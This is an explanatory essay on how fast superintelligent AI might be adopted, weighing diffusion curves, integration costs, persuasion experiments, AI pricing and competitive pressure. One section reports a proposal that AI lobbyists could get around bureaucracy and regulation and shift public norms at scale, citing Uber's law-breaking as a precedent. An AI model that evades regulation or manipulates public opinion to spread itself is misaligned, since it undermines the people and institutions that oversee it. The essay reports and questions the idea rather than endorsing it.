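# Would superintelligent AI be adopted quickly?

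## What adoption means and how its speed is measured

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at practically all cognitive work. People have long disagreed about whether and when such a system will arrive, and about whether it would then take months, years or decades to come into general use.

When superintelligence will arrive and how quickly it would be adopted are separate questions. Someone may expect it in 2028 and think that offices would need until 2050 to reorganise around it, while someone else may not expect it before 2060 but think that the economy would then absorb it in a year. Adoption speed is measured from the day the technology becomes available, whenever that is.

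Not everyone accepts the supposition. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They also think that AI improves largely through feedback from real use, in which case superintelligence would not be finished in a laboratory before anyone used it. A commenter on *The real AI deploys itself*, an essay that defends the opposite view, argues more mildly that weaker AI will come first, so firms will already have done much of their adapting when the strong kind appears. The question still matters despite these objections, since a large jump in capability would still have to spread from a few developers to everybody else. But an answer that assumes superintelligence will arrive in firms just like today's probably overstates the work left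 to do.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the cognitive work that people do for pay, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions vary. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one that covers every economically valuable task, but they point out that the set of such tasks changes, because once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses value and people move on to others. *The real AI deploys itself* uses the term "real AI" instead of AGI, for AI that is at least as good as top human scientists and also excels at selling and at learning new jobs. That is at or just below the threshold for superintelligence.

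Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy. Integration is the work of fitting the technology into a firm's data, software, permissions, procedures and jobs. Intensity of use is how much work people do with it. For example, an accounting firm adopts AI when its partners buy a subscription. It integrates the system by giving it access to client ledgers and deciding who signs off on its entries. Intensity is the share of the firm's bookkeeping then done with the system, which may be 2 percent or 90 percent.

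The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its being in wide use. Economists who estimate lags from historical data use a narrower definition, the years from a technology's invention to its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, estimated that the lag fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. Part of that fall may come from the method, because a technology invented after 2000 has not had time to show a lag of 50 years. These figures are also averages over whole countries, many of them poor, so they are a bad guide to how long a bank in London would take.

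### From invention to reorganised work

A technology goes through several stages before it changes how people work. In the 1930s, the economist Joseph Schumpeter distinguished invention, innovation and diffusion. *Time for a Change* (Grubler, 1997) illustrates them with nuclear power. The invention was Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago, which showed that controlled fission was possible. The innovation, meaning the first commercial use, came sixteen years later with the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Diffusion followed, and about forty years later more than a hundred reactors generated about 20 percent of American electricity. Grubler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations in which the gap between invention and first commercial use was typically fifteen to forty years.

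With AI, the invention is a method, such as the large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The innovation is a product, such as a code editor with such a model inside. A programmer or a firm then adopts the editor. Finally, procedures, job descriptions, company structure and sometimes laws change. Without these changes, the product only speeds up parts of the old routine. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, gives a different measure for each stage. Benchmarks measure methods, so a high score is not evidence about adoption. "Uplift" studies measure products by testing whether professionals do better with them than without them. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure the reorganisation that follows.

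A technology can be widely tried yet little used, because the early stages of adoption can run far ahead of the last one. Trying a free chatbot takes a minute, but handing it a tenth of one's job takes new habits, access to the right files and a manager's agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, though it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Farmers also started small with hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that reached the American market in the early 1930s. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that almost none of them planted their whole corn acreage with it on the first trial.

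### The S-curve and its arithmetic

Hybrid corn is also the classic case for the shape that diffusion takes. Griliches plotted the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed against time and got an S almost everywhere: slow growth, then fast growth, then slow growth again near the final level. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − t0)))

In this formula, t is the date, t0 is the date by which half the potential users have adopted, and b is the speed. If adoption levels off below 100 percent, one multiplies the right-hand side by that ceiling.

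To turn b into a number of years, it helps to look at the odds, that is, adopters divided by non-adopters. On the logistic curve the odds equal e^(b(t − t0)), so they grow by the same factor every year. At 10 percent adoption the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90 percent they are 9 to 1. Between those two dates they have grown 81-fold, which means that b multiplied by the elapsed time equals the natural logarithm of 81:

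time from 10% to 90% = ln(81) / b ≈ 4.4 / b

If b is 0.44 a year, the climb takes ten years, and about 11 percent of potential users switch during the busiest year. If b is 1.1, the climb takes four years, and about 27 percent switch during the busiest year.

Grubler measures diffusion over the same range, from 10 to 90 percent, so his American cases give a sense of how long diffusion takes. The values of b follow from the formula.

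| What spread | Years from 10% to 90% | b per year |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaced roads | 64 | 0.07 |
| Railways | 55 | 0.08 |
| Canals | 31 | 0.14 |
| Cars in place of horses | 12 | 0.37 |
| First worked case | 10 | 0.44 |
| Second worked case | 4 | 1.1 |

Even in the ten-year case, adoption would be faster than the car's replacement of the horse. Such comparisons depend on the thresholds used to measure adoption. Griliches, for instance, measured the time from 12 to 88 percent, and a rise that takes four years on his measure takes about 4.4 years on Grubler's.

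The S shape has held up well. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, assembled data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found the curves remarkably similar. Their point forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when they started from 5 percent adoption. However, the logistic was not the best-fitting curve. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, the doctoral thesis behind that work, finds that real diffusion is systematically asymmetric, whereas the logistic is symmetric. So ln(81)/b is good for rough comparisons but not for precise dates. The sample also consists of technologies that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often technologies with early enthusiasts fail to spread widely, as virtual reality headsets and the Segway did.

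### What the curve leaves out

The biggest omission from a logistic curve of adopters is how much each one uses the technology. The curve counts an accounting firm that uses it for 2 percent of its work the same as one that uses it for 90 percent. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) examined about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that the spread no longer followed a logistic curve once they measured intensity of use.

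Later work therefore estimates the lag and the intensity separately. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, start from the observation that a technology's curves in different countries have nearly the same shape but sit in different places. Fink and colleagues write the common curve as

y = β1 + β2·t + β3·ln(t − τ − β4)

where y is the logarithm of the output that a country produces with the technology and τ is the year of invention. The term β4 is the delay before the technology arrives, and it shifts the curve sideways. The term β1 shifts the curve up or down, and differences in it between countries, after a correction for the lag, reflect how intensively each one uses the technology.

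The time a technology takes to arrive and the intensity of its use can move in opposite directions. Comin and Mestieri found that, over two centuries, poor countries closed much of the gap in arrival times while the gap in intensity widened. Non-Western countries used the average technology at 47 percent of the Western level. Everyone could therefore have superintelligence within a year, yet it could still do little of the work after ten years. The share of cognitive work that AI takes over is the better thing to forecast, though it is much harder to observe than the number of subscribers.

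The parameter b also leaves out the long wait before take-off. It does not determine t0, so a technology can go almost unused for thirty years and then spread in four. Even on a perfect logistic curve, the rise from 0.1 to 10 percent takes 4.7/b years, slightly longer than the rise from 10 to 90 percent. Hybrid corn had such a wait in each region because breeders had to develop strains suited to each locality, which could be called integration work. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s, but the South had no equivalent until the mid-1940s.

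Forecasters have little data early in a technology's adoption. Wagenvoort shows that standard fitting techniques underestimate the ceiling of the curve, and that the error can persist even when 30 percent of the curve is visible. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against overconfident fits to young technologies and treats S-curves as regularities in past data rather than causes or laws. This last caution seems to matter most for superintelligence. The curve summarises how fast people took up earlier technologies but doesn't explain why they took that long, and the dispute is over whether the same reasons would still apply.

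### Why the speed matters

The speed of adoption determines how much time workers, firms and governments have to adjust. Cars displaced horses in twelve years, which according to Grubler was fast enough to hurt oat growers and blacksmiths badly. With b at 0.44, adoption goes from a quarter to three quarters in five years. With b at 1.1, it takes two years, which is one term in the US House of Representatives and not much longer than many retraining courses. A reply in the comments on *The real AI deploys itself* raises the possibility that obstacles to adoption vanish faster than society can keep up, with record unemployment as one result. But slow adoption would also delay whatever good superintelligent AI could do.

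### Three positions

*The real AI deploys itself* argues that deployment could be "lightning-quick". Its reasons are that enough expert labour can already overcome most obstacles to adoption, that sufficiently capable AI would supply this labour in abundance, and that rivals' gains would press holdouts to follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people, organisations and institutions adapt at their own pace, however good the technology is. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

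An intermediate view is that superintelligence would spread much faster than any earlier technology because it would do much of the integration itself. On this view, some steps would still have to wait for people to approve, learn or legislate, so adoption would take years rather than months.

The three positions disagree partly about what integration consists of. A superintelligence could do most of it if it is mostly cognitive work, but could only persuade people if it mostly depends on their consent to change. The positions also differ on how strongly lower costs and competition would press a reluctant firm to adopt, and on whether law, distrust or the caution of AI developers could withstand that pressure. Shortages of computing power or of capacity for physical work might slow adoption even if everyone were willing. Each side can cite the uneven adoption of present-day AI as evidence.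 On the fast view, current systems are too weak to remove the obstacles in their way, while on the slow view, the obstacles lie in the organisations and would remain even if AI were more capable.

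## The argument that AI would do its own integration work

The fast view depends on a claim about why new technologies spread slowly, which David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, makes in *The real AI deploys itself*. He lists four obstacles that people expect to slow AI down: it may need to learn from real-world trial and error, firms have to fit it into their workflows, leaders don't easily trust it, and regulation and bureaucracy get in the way. He agrees that all four will matter for the foreseeable future but thinks they would matter much less for AI as good as the best people.

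### The premises

The argument starts from the observation that people do the work of integrating new technology. When an insurer adopts a new claims system, a salesperson persuades it to buy, engineers connect the system to the old databases, consultants redesign the procedures, and trainers teach the staff. A firm with enough of these people can overcome many obstacles, but most firms can't find or afford enough of them.

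Sufficiently capable AI would do its own integration work. Engineering, consulting, training and selling are mostly cognitive work, so a superintelligence could do them, and its developer could run many copies at once. Krueger imagines a team of superhuman scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists working for any AI company that wants people to use its product.

If AI can do its own integration work, the obstacles to adopting it shrink as it improves, because a better AI would also be better at advising on integration. This did not happen with electricity. However good electric motors became, people still had to work out where to put the machines in a factory and how to retrain the foreman.

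Suppose that fitting AI into an accounting firm takes 2,000 hours of specialists' time at £150 an hour, and then saves the firm £100,000 a year. The project costs £300,000 and takes three years to pay for itself, so many partners would put it off. If AI did 1,800 of those hours for next to nothing, the cost would fall to about £30,000 and the firm would earn it back in under four months. However, the remaining 200 hours might be meetings, approvals and training sessions spread over two years, which cheaper labour would not speed up. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect cheaper integration than faster integration.

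### Hiring a worker instead of installing a tool

A drop-in worker is an AI that a firm can give a job to as it would a new employee, without redesigning the work first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected such a worker to be much easier to integrate than the weaker models before it, which need a lot of custom engineering to be useful. Krueger likewise thinks that real AI would settle in at least as smoothly as a new star employee. It might need some training, which it could get by shadowing existing staff and talking to them about their work.

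AI that does the work itself can be adopted faster than a tool that workers have to learn to use. Illustrators may need years to get the most out of new drawing software, but a magazine editor who is happy with a machine's pictures can stop commissioning illustrators in an afternoon.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks people who expect slow integration how highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately. Byrnes thinks that AGI could do it the same way. New technologies take decades to spread through an economy, but an enterprising immigrant may take only months, because she looks for places where she can be useful and nobody has to reorganise anything before she starts. A forecast of how quickly AI will be adopted therefore depends heavily on whether the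 forecaster thinks AI will be more like a new technology or a skilled immigrant.

Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, blames economics courses for leading people to compare AI with earlier technologies. The courses teach students to divide the economy into labour and capital, and students then class AI as capital because it isn't human. But AGI as he defines it could learn new skills and found and run companies, as ambitious adults do, so it would not always need an existing firm to adopt it. An accounting firm staffed entirely by AI from the start would have no old procedures to change. It would still need clients, a bank account and any required licences, but it would avoid most of the integration work that slows older firms.

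The immigrant comparison uses the easiest cases, though. Even a very able newcomer often starts below the level she will eventually reach. She can find odd jobs within days, but no bank will let her run a trading desk in her first month unless she has run one elsewhere. A government also decides whether she may work at all. Newcomers are usually few compared with the existing workforce, so they have experienced colleagues to learn from. Krueger's plan to train AI by shadowing relies on such colleagues. If AI is about to replace a whole department, the people it shadows have a good reason to keep useful knowledge to themselves.

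### Learning the job

Patel goes further than Byrnes and argues that AI would be much easier to bring into a company than a person would be. It could read all of the company's messages and shared files in minutes, while a new hire picks up the same knowledge over months of meetings and small mistakes.

Fast reading only helps with what somebody has written down, and Patel himself stresses that much of a job is not. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why human workers are valuable, which is that nobody has to build a separate training programme for each lab's way of preparing slides. Since every job involves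 many such judgements each day, he argues, an AI with a fixed set of skills could not take over even one job. It would have to learn from experience and from spoken or written feedback, as people do. In December 2025, Patel expected AI developers to release something they would call continual learning within about a year, but thought the human-level kind might take another five to ten.

Once AI could learn in this way, what one copy learned could reach all the others. Patel takes up a suggestion by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, that agents would do jobs and send what they learned back to a central model, which would combine it. This could speed up adoption a lot. The first hospital to use AI for discharge letters might spend a year getting it right, while the five-hundredth would get a system that had already learned from what went wrong at the other 499. Patel expects diminishing returns: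 the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed. This would limit how clever the central model could get from working, but it would help adoption happen quickly, because later firms would not have to wait long for most of the useful lessons.

However, firms would have to agree to share what their copies learn. What a copy learns inside a law firm includes clients' secrets and the firm's own methods, and sharing it would benefit the firm's rivals rather than the firm. A superintelligence could probably separate the general lessons from the confidential ones, but the firm would have to trust it to do so.

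### The risk of a bad hire

Patel also compares hiring to a "lemons" market, where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. The economist George Akerlof described such a market in 1970, using the example of used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth £10,000 and half are lemons worth £4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer will offer no more than the average, £7,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, so only lemons remain for sale, and buyers lower their offers.

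Employers face a similar problem. A candidate knows more about how hard she works than an interviewer can find out, and the people most eager to change jobs may be the ones their current employers are happiest to lose. Firms protect themselves with interviews, references and probation periods, all of which take time. Patel argues that a firm that wanted another AI worker would just start another copy of a model it had already vetted.

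Patel adds that people vary enormously in how much they contribute to office work, especially where one weak contribution can spoil the whole result, while copies of a model are about equally able at any given time. Only a few firms can now employ the best people. If a model matched those people, every firm could have as many copies as it could pay to run, so he thinks the effect might be explosive.

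The ease of hiring AI seems to be an advantage, but it brings a risk that hiring people doesn't. If a firm uses the same model in every job, a flaw in the model affects all of them, whereas a bad employee does damage in only one. A careful firm would therefore vet a model much more thoroughly than it vets a person. The lemons problem also remains to some extent, because the developer may know of faults that the buyer doesn't. The firm could test the model on a year of its own past cases, a longer test than any job candidate would accept, but even that might miss a failure that happens once in ten years.

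### Redesigning, selling and lobbying

A drop-in worker does a job as it already exists, but the larger gains may come from changing the job. Krueger suggests that AI companies could offer firms free AI consultants, who would draw up a convincing integration plan, and a free month with an "AI workforce". The trial would remove much of the risk of trying AI, because the firm could run it alongside its staff, compare the results and cancel if the AI did worse.

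Drawing up a plan for a reorganisation is probably easier than carrying it out. Someone with authority still has to choose which departments will shrink, tell the people in them and take the blame if it goes wrong. So the quickest way to adopt AI, which is to put it into existing jobs, may not be the most profitable. A firm could have AI in half its posts within months and still be years from the structure that would make the best use of it.

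Krueger argues that AI could win over reluctant managers because it would be an excellent salesperson. It would understand why they hesitated and respond to their worries, and if a manager insisted on dealing with a person, AI could coach a human salesperson. He expects the same skills to work in politics. AI lobbyists could resist regulation and find ways around bureaucracy, and millions of copies acting together might shift public norms. He cites Uber as a precedent, since it broke laws to grow as quickly as possible, until its customers were hooked and opposing it seemed politically unwise.

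Unlike the other mechanisms, selling and lobbying only succeed if people change their minds. Experiments now provide good evidence on how well AI can persuade people.

### How well AI persuades people now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 online survey participants. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Participants did not know whether their partner was an AI or a person. The researchers compared the results with those of people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

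AI outperformed every human group, including elite debaters who chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
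| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written instead. They still trailed AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

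In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the share of the bonus that people gave by 6.6 percentage points, and AI increased it by 21.3.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

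A board deciding whether to hand its claims department to AI is much harder to persuade. Its members have money and careers at stake, can ask their own experts, and talk to one another before they vote. They can also spend a week checking what they are told, which matters because AI's advantage came from making more claims than a person could fit into the same conversation. In the experiments, AI led human persuaders by 5.4 points among better-informed participants and by 7.0 among the less informed, which suggests that knowing the subject would protect board members only a little. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech or face-to-face meetings, and they note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited.

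A legislature also hears from organised opponents, and a trade union could argue against adoption with the same AI that a developer uses to argue for it. Krueger concedes that human labour can create friction as well as remove it, and there is no reason to expect AI labour to be different. If both sides have equally good advocates, better persuasion does not clearly favour adoption.

The fading of the effect matters less for a sale than for a reorganisation, because a signed contract remains in force after the enthusiasm has gone, while a year-long reorganisation needs people to keep agreeing throughout. The AI in these experiments was far short of superintelligence, yet it persuaded 48 percent of those who had opposed a proposal to support it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various human groups. The results probably understate what a superintelligence could do in a short chat with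 a stranger, but they are weak evidence about how well it could persuade boards and legislatures.

### What a new employee has and an AI lacks

The comparison with a new employee leaves out the employee's legal status. At present, an AI can't hold a professional licence, owe duties to an employer or answer in court for what it does, as an employee can. This hardly matters for much office work, since the firm already answers for what its software does. It does matter for an audit opinion or a prescription, which the rules usually require a qualified person to sign.

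Accountability affects more jobs than licensing does. A manager can leave an employee alone with the accounts partly because the employee knows the firm can dismiss or sue her. Nobody loses a career when a copy of an AI is switched off, so a manager who remains responsible for the AI's work will want to check it, which takes time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper by researchers at MIT, WashU and UCLA, concludes that if machines do the vast majority of tasks, people's ability to control and benefit from the economy will depend on how well they monitor and verify what the machines do (described by Clark, 2026, in his AI newsletter, *Import AI 447*).

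If that is right, checking could become the scarce skilled labour that delays adoption. A second AI could check the first, but the manager would need a reason to trust it too, and a copy of the first may well have the same faults. A developer could help by accepting liability for its system's mistakes, or by paying an insurer to do so. That might persuade a cautious manager more than making the system more intelligent would.

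Trust is the one area where an AI might have an advantage over a newcomer. A new colleague brings a CV and a couple of references, while each new copy of a model that had already worked in ten thousand firms would bring a longer record than any person has. But that record would not give it a relationship with the people at the firm. Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion by strangers, and they warn that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. In most firms, those persuaders are the colleagues whose jobs are in question.

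### Whether the argument is true by definition

Krueger writes that real AI would "by definition" be at least as good as top human scientists at learning from limited experiments. Byrnes includes the ability to run a company in his definition of AGI, and Patel suggests defining it as AI that can completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Definitions like these make it possible to explain away any slow rollout by concluding that the AI was not real AI. Patel comes close to this when he calls slow diffusion an excuse for missing capabilities, partly because AI developers' revenue is low. He also defends moving the goalposts. He says that if someone in 2020 had shown him Gemini 3, a Google model from late 2025, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work.

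The argument still has some merit, because a superintelligence would by definition be the best integration consultant in the world, and probably the best salesperson. But that definition doesn't determine how quickly a client would reorganise, just as being the best lawyer doesn't bring forward a court date. We would need evidence about firms to know whether expert labour is what most of them lack.

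If a shortage of skilled labour were the main obstacle to integrating new technology, the organisations that can afford to hire the most of it should integrate far faster than everyone else. Large banks and government departments can hire almost any number of consultants, yet their big computer projects are notorious for running late. Krueger could reply that really good consultants are scarce at any price, and that is surely part of the explanation. Another part is presumably that many people have to agree, and better consultants don't reduce that number. Krueger relies partly on persuasion to win those people over, but he expects the last holdouts to give in because their competitors will already have adopted AI.

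## The argument that money and rivalry would force rapid adoption

A manager who dislikes AI may still adopt it if it costs a tenth of what her staff cost, or if a competitor that uses it is taking her customers. The more a firm would save by switching or lose by waiting, the stronger this pressure would be.

### The wage bill

People who find the savings irresistible often put the world's wage bill at about $50 trillion a year. That would be about 42 percent of world output, which was $118.2 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The figure depends on what counts as wages. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) uses data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, which counts wages, benefits in kind, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income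 that pays for their own work. If all of that came to half of world output, it would be $59 trillion. So $50 trillion is about right and may be a little low, although the ILO also finds that workers' share of world income is shrinking, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024).

AI could save firms only part of the roughly $50 trillion a year that goes to workers. Much of that money goes to people who build, clean, farm and nurse, and AI without robots couldn't take over their jobs. Some of the rest goes to office workers in poor countries, where an AI that costs $10,000 a year would not tempt an employer who pays a clerk $3,000. Even so, a tenth of the total would be about $5 trillion a year, more than enough to interest investors.

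Firms may also prefer to use AI to do more work with the same people. The consultancy PwC reports that headcount is growing faster at the companies most exposed to AI than at the least exposed, and that the companies with the biggest productivity gains don't use AI only to cut costs. However, companies that are doing well tend both to hire and to invest in new technology, so AI may not be causing the hiring. Unlike today's AI, a superintelligence could also do most of the extra office work that growth creates.

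### The price of AI work

AI work has become cheaper, though researchers disagree about how much. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used (the short pieces of text that sellers charge for) by the lowest price on offer. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were bigger and did more reasoning before they answered.

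Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an even steeper fall in cost, by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives one of their examples. In early 2025, it cost about $0.30 a question for OpenAI's o3 model to reach a certain score on a test of doctoral-level science. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

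In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much smaller fall using a different measure. Gundlach and colleagues followed a buyer who always picks one of the cheapest models for a particular test, while Zhu estimated how list prices per token changed across the whole market for models of the same capability. These prices fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Nearly all of the fall came from new models that were more capable but cost about the same, while the prices of existing models barely changed. Prices for the same capability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

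| What is priced | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a given test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Reaching a given test score (Emberson and Roodman) | From 2023 | 13 times cheaper |
| A token at constant capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times cheaper |
| Running the best models on a test (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3 to 18 times dearer |

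A firm cares about the cost of a finished task, and cheaper tokens don't help if the model uses ten times as many. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier result on the cost per task because the data can't show whether it rose or fell. The token counts all come from the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. Gundlach and colleagues therefore have the better evidence on the cost per task, at least for test questions. Few firms would save as much as their figures suggest, because real users don't keep switching to the cheapest model, as Pplware points out.

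A superintelligence would probably be expensive at first, as the best models are now. But Emberson and Roodman found that the price of a given level of performance falls by 66 percent a quarter when that level is new and by 32 percent a quarter two years later, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. If a superintelligence cost $500,000 a year for each job it did, a fall of 66 percent a quarter would bring the price below $60,000 within six months, provided that there was enough computing power to meet demand. Competition between sellers would also help lower prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026.

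### How soon switching would pay for itself

Suppose a job costs a firm $100,000 a year and an AI could do the same work for $10,000, saving $90,000 a year. If integrating the AI cost $150,000, the firm would recover that in 20 months. If AI did most of the integration and brought the cost down to $30,000, the firm would recover it in four months.

Today's AI can't yet fill such a post. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, including the two that lead its index of capabilities, none met the standard it sets for employees. A superintelligence would meet it by definition, but the firm might still want a person to check the work. Eurasia Review's *Moore’s Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer*, an opinion piece, argues that buyers should look at the full cost of a problem that stays solved, including corrections and repeat contacts from customers. Suppose that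 checking and corrections cost $40,000 a year:

| Who does the integration | Checking, per year | Saving, per year | Switching cost | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | $90,000 | $150,000 | 20 months |
| Mostly AI | None | $90,000 | $30,000 | 4 months |
| People | $40,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | 36 months |
| Mostly AI | $40,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | 7 months |

Once AI is much cheaper than a worker, further price cuts barely shorten the payback period. If the AI in the first row cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the payback period would fall only from 20 months to 18. Cheaper integration would shorten it far more, so the argument from money depends heavily on the claim that AI would do its own integration work.

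Wages may also fall. If displaced workers offer to do the job for $60,000, the saving drops to $50,000 and the payback period with human integration is again 36 months. This would slow the switch, although workers in rich countries could hardly live on $10,000, the wage needed to match the AI's price.

### Why a firm might wait

A short payback doesn't prove that a firm should switch today, because switching may be cheaper next year. Suppose that the cost of switching halves every year. A firm that waits a year saves half the cost but goes without $90,000 of savings, so, leaving interest aside, it does better to wait if switching costs more than $180,000. More generally, it should wait if

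d × C > S

where C is the cost of switching now, d is the fraction by which that cost will fall over the next year, and S is the yearly saving.

Fast improvement can therefore delay adoption. A firm that faces a switching cost of $240,000 and expects it to stay the same should switch now, since it would recover the cost in 32 months. If it expects the cost to halve in a year, it should wait, because the $120,000 it saves on switching exceeds the $90,000 it loses by waiting. But very fast improvement shortens the wait. With a switching cost of $1 million, a firm would wait three years if the cost halved every year, but only one year if it fell by 95 percent a year.

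Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's Law* raises the question of why anyone would adopt AI now if a better and cheaper service is only weeks or months away. A lower subscription price next year is no reason to wait, since a firm that subscribes today can pay the lower price next year too. But the firm does have a good reason to wait until models change less often if each new model would require it to repeat spending it can't recover, such as the cost of connecting the system to its records.

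Waiting makes much less sense if a superintelligence does the integration. With a switching cost of $30,000, a firm can't save more than $30,000 by waiting, and it loses $90,000 for each year it waits. Some of the remaining costs, such as severance pay and months of negotiation with staff, may not fall at all. They could make the project unattractive, but waiting wouldn't reduce them. The case for waiting is therefore strongest in the years before superintelligence, when firms can see that something much easier to install is coming.

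### What rivals add

Competition makes waiting more expensive. Suppose a firm would lose $60,000 of profit if its rivals used AI for a year and it did not. Waiting would then cost it $150,000 in total, so it should wait only if switching costs more than $300,000. The firm with the $240,000 switching cost, which would have waited a year without this loss, now switches immediately.

This holds only if a rival adopts AI. Three large insurers might each prefer that another went first and made the expensive mistakes. As long as none of them adopts it, none loses customers by waiting. Once one does, it can cut its premiums, and the other two lose business every month they delay. They may also have to pass most of their savings on to customers, so they would be adopting AI more to survive than to increase their profits. This could produce a long delay followed by a rush to adopt.

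### The most aggressive adopters

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they look only at the most conservative users of AI and that the most aggressive users will determine how quickly it is adopted. It compares two ways for AI to enter a hospital. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, held long meetings, paid millions of dollars, hired IT experts and sent its doctors on training courses. Now a doctor needs no one's approval to type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether she has missed anything.

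The post cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It doesn't give sample sizes or explain how the pollsters chose respondents. The figure for legal professionals is especially hard to believe. On a logistic curve, it implies a profession could go from 10 to 90 percent adoption in 19 months, far faster than cars replaced horses. Some of the increase may come from a change in the question or in who answered it. One author, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, says the figure for doctors feels right, but doctors there probably use more AI than most. The surveys are reasonable evidence that informal use is common, but they don't reliably measure how common it is.

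Even if the figures are right, informal use doesn't bring the savings that the argument from money depends on. A lawyer who uses AI to finish a contract in one hour instead of five may go home early or do a more careful job, but her firm still pays her the same salary. If she hides her use of AI because the rules forbid it, the firm can't reorganise around it either. Informal use does make official adoption easier, since people who have relied on AI privately for a year will probably need less training and persuasion.

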